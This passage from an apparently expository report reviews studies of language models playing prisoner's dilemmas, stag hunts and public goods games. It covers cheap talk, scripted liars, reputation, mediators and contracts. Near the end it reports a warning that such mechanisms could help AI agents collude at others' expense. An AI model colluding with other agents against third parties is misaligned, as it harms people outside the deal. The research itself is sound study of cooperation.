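1. The model describes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in words.
2. A language model turns them into programs.
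3. The programs play each other for 1,000 rounds a match, with the payoffs of this report's running dilemma. In some tournaments, each move has a 10% chance of being reversed.
4. A simulated population of 12 agents evolves on the basis of these results. Each agent has one of the three attitudes and uses a random strategy of that type in each match. More successful attitudes spread until only one is left.

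The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 simulations that used strategies from the plainest prompt. The mixed population starts with four agents of each attitude, and the aggressive population starts with eight aggressive agents out of twelve.

| Model | Mixed | Mixed, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
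| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Aggression usually lost because the models' aggressive programs earned little. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies, two cooperative programs playing each other averaged 2.98 points each per round, and two aggressive ones averaged 1.00. When the two types met, each averaged about 1.89. A cooperative program therefore did better than an aggressive one against either type, so the evolutionary competition between them was not a dilemma.

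Other prompts produced a stag hunt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the dilemma disguised as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, its cooperative programs averaged 2.57 points when playing each other, and its aggressive programs averaged 1.29. In a mixed match, the aggressive program averaged 1.80 and the cooperative one 0.99. These payoffs have a critical belief of about 0.28. With eight aggressive agents at the start, cooperative agents earned slightly less than aggressive ones, and aggression took over in 65% of simulations. With errors, it took over in 77%, the highest rate in the study.

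Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies usually made the aggressive ones more effective. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive takeovers in the mixed population rose from 2% to 23%. Some of the apparent preference for cooperation may therefore come from poor first attempts at exploitation, which better models or more careful prompts could improve. For GPT-5.4 Mini, however, rewriting raised cooperative takeovers from 53% to 70%.

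Errors reduced cooperation for most combinations of model and prompt, as they did for Tit for Tat. In the mixed population, errors lowered the rate of cooperative takeovers by about 6 percentage points on average for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 points for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original study. Zúñiga Bolívar did not find this difference statistically significant.

Studies do not agree on which company's models cooperate most. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Payne and Alloui-Cros, who ran evolutionary tournaments with GPT, Gemini and Claude models, also found OpenAI's models cooperative and Google's aggressive. Vallinder and Hughes found that Claude did best and GPT worst in a game where players donate to strangers based on reputation. Willis and co-authors later simulated hundreds of agents and found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. These studies used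 different models and different games, so they cannot show which of the two changed the ranking.

### What causes the differences between models

Affonso concludes that the company behind a model predicts its cooperation better than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation does. The best evidence is that all four of Anthropic's larger models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. The other companies' models varied far more, from 1.5% to 53.7% for OpenAI and from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google. Affonso also compared the wording of the models' reasoning. Models from the same company tended to resemble each other, but this tendency disappeared when he left out Anthropic.

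Changes between generations are just as irregular, although Affonso describes a steady decline at OpenAI and a steady rise at Google. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. At Google, cooperation rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 36%, was well below Gemini 3 Pro. A company that replaces a model with a newer one cannot assume that the new model will cooperate as much.

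Affonso's three comparisons of models with and without extended reasoning do not show that reasoning generally makes models more selfish. Such an effect might be expected, since step-by-step reasoning helps models identify defection as the dominant strategy. Guzman Piedrahita and co-authors claim such an effect in the title of their 2025 paper, *Corrupted by reasoning: Reasoning language models become free-riders in public goods games*.

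| Model | Cooperation without extended reasoning | Cooperation with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 31.0% | 36.6% |

The first two rows are the better test because they compare the same model with reasoning switched on or off. The differences there are small. DeepSeek V3 and R1 are separate models, so they may differ in more than reasoning. Extended reasoning did improve all three models' results in games that reward thinking several steps ahead. In repeated games, better reasoning can also favour cooperation, since a player that thinks ahead can see that a partner like Tit for Tat will retaliate.

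Safety training is another possible cause. Companies train models on human ratings of their answers, and Anthropic also uses constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Affonso suggests that constitutional AI explains why Anthropic's models are so alike, but acknowledges that he cannot identify the cause from his data. The companies' models also differ in many other ways, including training text and size.

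To isolate the effect of safety training, a study would have the same model play the same games against the same partners before and after that training. Neither Affonso nor Cobben and colleagues made this comparison. Piche and colleagues, described earlier, did compare models before and after training, but they trained them on the games themselves. The nearest evidence in Affonso's review is a study by Cheung and co-authors, who compared base models with versions trained on human ratings. They found that this training strengthened biases in moral decisions, including a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. This bias could favour whichever move a scenario describes as holding back, which is often cooperation in GT-HarmBench's dilemmas and may be hare in its stag hunts.

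## Messages, mediators and agreements

In most of the experiments described so far, the players could neither talk to each other nor commit themselves in advance. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that bind no one and don't directly affect the payoffs. Such messages can change only what the players believe about each other. Mediators, contracts and reputation systems also change what a player can gain by defecting.

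### What a promise tells the listener

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection dominates, so a player has no reason to keep a promise to cooperate. Every player still has a reason to make one, since even a defector earns 4 more if the partner cooperates. The listener therefore can't use the promise to predict what the player will do.

In the stag hunt, a player who promises to hunt stag and is believed does best to keep the promise, because stag is the best reply to a partner who hunts stag. The economist Joseph Farrell argued in 1987 that cheap talk can help players settle on one of several equilibria in this way.

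Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the promise may still carry no information. Suppose a player distrusts its partner and has decided to hunt hare. In the running example, it will earn 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 if the partner hunts hare, so it too wants the partner to hunt stag. It would announce "stag", just as a player that intends to hunt stag would. If both kinds of player send the same message, the listener should not change its beliefs.

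The objection depends on the small difference between T and P, which earlier seemed harmless.

| Game | Would a speaker keep a promise that the partner believes? | Would a player who plans to defect make the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Running prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, P = 1) | No | Yes, to gain 4 |
| Running stag hunt (T = 3, P = 2) | Yes | Yes, to gain 1 |
| Stag hunt with T equal to P | Yes | No reason to |
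| Stag hunt with T below P | Yes | No, it would lose |

Even where hare hunters have a motive to lie, talk can help if some of them are honest. Suppose a listener thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. If all stag hunters announce "stag" and a fraction x of hare hunters do too, hearing "stag" raises the listener's estimate of the probability that its partner will hunt stag to 1/(1 + x). This is above the 2/3 needed in the running example if fewer than half of hare hunters lie.

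Farrell and Matthew Rabin, in a 1996 review of cheap talk, accepted the logic of Aumann's objection but still expected talk to help players coordinate on hunting stag. Lying earns 3, so it makes sense only for a player who does not expect to earn 4. A player who expects its partner to believe the message does better by hunting stag too. Aumann's argument is therefore strongest when a player decides what to do before speaking, and weaker when the player speaks first.

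Skyrms, building on an idea of Arthur Robson's, approached signals through evolution, where nobody has to reason about motives. Suppose a few newcomers join a population of hare hunters and send a signal that nobody else uses. They hunt stag with anyone who sends it and hare with everyone else. They earn 2 from the original population, like everyone else, and 4 from each other, so they spread. A rare cheat who sends the signal and then hunts hare earns only 3 from them. In the prisoner's dilemma, similar newcomers could also spread at first, but a cheat would earn 5 from them and take over.

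People coordinate better after talking. In 1992, Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested a stag hunt that paid a player 1,000 points for hunting stag with a partner, 800 for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag alone. In the later rounds, no pairs reached the stag equilibrium without messages, 53% did when one player could announce a move, and 91% did when both could. But hare paid 800 whatever the partner did, so a hare hunter in this game had nothing to gain by lying.

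Experiments disagree about how well messages work when each player gains from the other hunting stag. In 2000, Gary Charness found that messages still worked well if players sent them before choosing a move, but much less well if they sent them afterward. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton found in 2001 that agreements were more fragile under this condition, as Aumann had argued. David Sally found in a 1995 review that people also cooperate more in one-shot dilemmas after talking, although the payoffs give them no reason to.

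### One word among four language models

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four language models play a three-round stag hunt. Hunting stag earned a player 10 if all four did it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always earned 3. To expect at least as much from stag as from hare, a player had to be at least 30% sure that all three others would hunt stag, or about 67% sure of each if they chose independently.

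In some groups, each model broadcast a single word before every round. The groups contained either four different models or two pairs from the same families.

| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two same-family pairs | 52.2% | 100% |

Over the three rounds, the paired groups averaged 17.9 points without messages and 30 with them. Hunting hare in every round would have earned 9. The models soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together", which did not name a move, worked less well.

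The effect is large, but the messages may not have caused all of it. The prompt for the message stage told each model that its word should help it coordinate with the others. No group received that instruction without also exchanging words, so the instruction alone might have encouraged some stag hunting. The experiment also did not test Aumann's objection, because the payoff for hare was 3 whatever the others did.

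Madmoun and Lahlou contrast this result with a training curriculum. Their models played a series of short games, beginning with a three-round prisoner's dilemma, before a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson that went into the next prompt. Models that went through the full series earned 153.6 tokens in the last game, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by models with no preparation.

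The lessons caused the harm because the models learned from them that early defection is best in very short games and applied this to a longer game, where it was bad advice. When the researchers replaced the lessons with vague remarks such as "Consider your options carefully", models that played the same series earned 251.1.

The results for messages and training come from different games, so they don't show that messages work better than training. When Madmoun and Lahlou added messages to the public goods game, the outcome depended on the payoffs. In the standard version, a contributor got back only 0.4 of each token, so contributing lowered its own payoff, as cooperating does in a prisoner's dilemma. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. This 31% loss is slightly larger than the loss from the curriculum. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that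 models that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

In another version, a contributor got back the whole token, so players lost nothing by cooperating. Messages then raised contributions from 55% to 100%. The average payoff rose only from 457.9 to 480, although ten rounds of full contributions without punishment would have yielded 800, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers also used this version to check OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Cooperation rose from 0% to 100%, which shows that messages can coordinate these models but not that messages can overcome a temptation to defect.

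### When some players lie

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used the same four-player stag hunt but replaced one or two of the models with a simple program that announced "stag" in every round but hunted hare. In a milder version, the program hunted hare only half the time. Each game lasted five rounds, and everyone could see all earlier messages and moves.

| Liars in the group | Stag choices by the other players | Rounds in which all four hunted stag | Other players' average payoff |
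|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 77% | 8.0 |
| One, hunting hare half the time | 61% | 12% | 2.4 |
| One, always hunting hare | 50% | 0% | 1.5 |
| Two, always hunting hare | 43% | 0% | 1.7 |

The two zeros follow from the rule that all four players must hunt stag. The fall in the honest players' stag choices, from 89% to 50%, better measures how much one liar reduced trust. With a permanent liar, 98% of the honest players hunted stag in the first round, but only 43% did in the second round.

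No hunt can succeed once a permanent liar is in the group, yet the honest players kept hunting stag so often that they earned only half the 3 points a round that hare guarantees. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal and earned 2.42 a round. Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting stag and earned 0.45. El Mir and colleagues call this gap an "alignment tax" and suggest that training models to be cooperative may make them easier to exploit, though they say they cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between the models. Continuing to hunt stag also helped nobody, so it may show poor reasoning more than kindness.

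Against the player that lied half the time, the three honest players lost points by giving up on stag. They would have averaged 5 points a round instead of 2.4 if all three had always hunted it. In later groups, GPT-4o sometimes hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had lied. In one recorded explanation, it treated differences in how the others had capitalised "stag" as a possible sign of uncertainty.

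A selfish player would not lie in this game, because lying earns 3 and a joint hunt earns 10. The liars are closer to faulty or hostile agents than to selfish ones. These experiments have not yet included Aumann's selfish liar, who gains when others hunt stag.

A group that can succeed without everyone should lose less to unreliable members. Liu and colleagues tested this with groups of five copies of the same model, which needed only three stag hunters to succeed. Their simulator secretly reversed some players' moves and rewrote their public reports to match. The hunt succeeded 97% of the time when this was done to one player in five, and 12% of the time when it was done to four in five.

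Most of this fall came directly from the simulator's changes to the moves, because a hunt fails if four stag choices are turned into hare. When hunts are scored by the moves the models originally chose, success fell only from 97% to 78%. The models did respond to the public reports, and were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all earlier reports showed stag than when none did. But the altered reports correctly described the altered moves, so the experiment measures the effect of unreliable partners better than that of dishonest messages.

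### What players can see of each other

Players may also lose trust when they know they are missing information. El Mir and colleagues arranged four honest players in a ring, where each saw messages only from its two neighbours. All four hunted stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt explained this limit, but in every round when the researchers hid the same messages without telling the players.

The researchers conclude that thinking about hidden messages lowers the success rate, rather than the missing messages themselves. This is hard to judge because their two prompts also differed in other ways. The prompt that explained the limit on which messages players could see also asked the models to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The other prompt left out the number of players and hid some of their past moves. Even when everyone could see every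 message, success was 70% with the first prompt and 100% with the second, so the wording must explain part of the difference.

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, studied ten copies of a small Qwen model that could not send messages, and varied how many of the others' past moves each copy could see. In their stag hunt, the payoff was 20 for a joint hunt and 12 for hare, and the hunt succeeded only if all ten players took part. A player therefore had to be at least about 94% sure that each of the others would hunt for hunting to be the better choice.

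Neither the amount of information nor the choice of who observed whom had a statistically significant effect in the stag hunt. Groups that saw no individual moves already earned about 81% of the maximum, compared with 94% for groups that saw everything. The prompt probably helped, since it included a statement that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag.

Ilami and Heydari found that full visibility of contributions reduced the group's total payoff by 41% in a public goods game where a contributor got back half of each token. Players who could see low contributions tended to copy them. Transparency can therefore spread defection when defecting earns more, although this result comes from a single small model.

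### Penalties and payments

In the running prisoner's dilemma example, the effect of a penalty depends on which defections it covers. The table shows an agent's payoffs under three rules, each with a penalty or payment of 3.

| Rule | Both cooperate | Agent defects on a cooperator | Agent cooperates with a defector | Both defect | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
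| Fine for defecting on a cooperator | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| Fine for every defection | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 | Cooperation dominates |
| Defector pays the cooperator it exploits | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Cooperation dominates |

All three rules work only if the amount exceeds 2, which is the gain from exploiting a cooperator. A fine that applies only to defecting on a cooperator removes the temptation to exploit, but a player who cooperates alone still loses 1, so the players have to trust each other. With a fine of 3, the critical belief is 1/2. Raising the fine to 4 lowers it to 1/3 and also removes the motive to lie, because a defector then earns 1 whatever its partner does. Cheap talk, which is useless in the original game, could then help the players cooperate.

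A fine on every defection makes trust unnecessary, because a player then does better by cooperating even if the other defects. A payment to the exploited cooperator has the same effect by compensating them for the risk, and it does not punish mutual defection. In the running stag hunt example, even a payment of 1 from a hare hunter to a lone stag hunter halves the critical belief, from 2/3 to 1/3.

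Such a payment is an example of what *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a contract: payments between the players that depend on their moves and add up to zero. The players have to accept the contract before it takes effect. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that payments each player can promise on its own do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so later designs include this requirement.

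### Mediators and reputation

A mediator can make a player's cooperation depend on the partner's at the moment they choose. The mediator in GT-HarmBench only gave advice, but this kind moves for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then a third option in the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, alongside cooperating and defecting.

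| Agent's payoff | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Agent cooperates** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it gives a payoff of 3 instead of 1 if the partner delegates too. The agent needs to trust the mediator but not its partner. A mediator that hunts stag only when both players delegate gives the same protection in the stag hunt.

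Reputation can give players who keep changing partners the same incentives as repeated play with one partner. Each player sees a record of what its new partner did before. If every later partner defects against a player with a bad record, a player who defects once loses as much as it would if a single partner retaliated permanently. In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, this deters defection if the chance of another round is at least one half.

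If a player's record lists only its own moves, other players can't tell whether it defected to punish a known defector or to exploit a cooperator. If they then punish it, nobody has a reason to punish defectors. A record that also shows how the player's earlier partners had behaved can distinguish punishment from exploitation, but it gives players more to interpret.

### Comparing the mechanisms

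Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts using the same models and games. They first proved that each mechanism can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round, and the proof for reputation uses the fuller record. As with the folk theorem, defection by everyone remains an equilibrium, so the proof does not show that players will cooperate.

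Six language models, told to maximise their own points, played four games in every combination of partners. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan, the models voted, and the winning plan took effect. For repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds.

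The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the score after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own moves | 0.32 | Not tested |
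| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models nearly always defected, and GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. Selection then removed GPT-4o. With a mechanism, selection favoured cooperation because models that used the mechanism effectively earned more.

Contracts outperformed mediation largely because the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B, often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 under mediation. Once selection had reduced the share of such models, even repeating the game brought nearly full cooperation, with nobody needed to enforce an agreement. But the simulation only changed the mix of six existing models, so it does not show what would happen if the models trained against each other.

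The average score under contracts can also be high even when individual scores are unequal. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, above the score for full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

Reputation failed mainly because the models did not reward good records. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the incentives favour. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post about the study, Tewolde suggests that the models lacked a shared norm for interpreting records and that extra history may have become clutter. He stresses that the study tested particular versions of each mechanism, so a better reputation system might rank higher.

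In a follow-up study that Tewolde describes, models generally cooperated more when a score indicated that their partner made similar decisions. Whether the score came from a meaningful test or was random made little difference.

Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the stag hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. Joint cooperation is already an equilibrium in a stag hunt, so a clear signal might be enough, whereas a contract gives players terms to work out. Contracts can therefore be a poor choice when players lack only confidence in each other, even though they did best in the dilemmas.

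Every contract and mediator in CoopEval also worked as promised, so no model had to deal with an unpaid contract or a dishonest mediator. The experiments with liars suggest that this reliability could matter a lot. Tewolde also warns that the same mechanisms could help agents collude at the expense of others, much as an enforceable contract to stay silent would help the two bank robbers in the original story.
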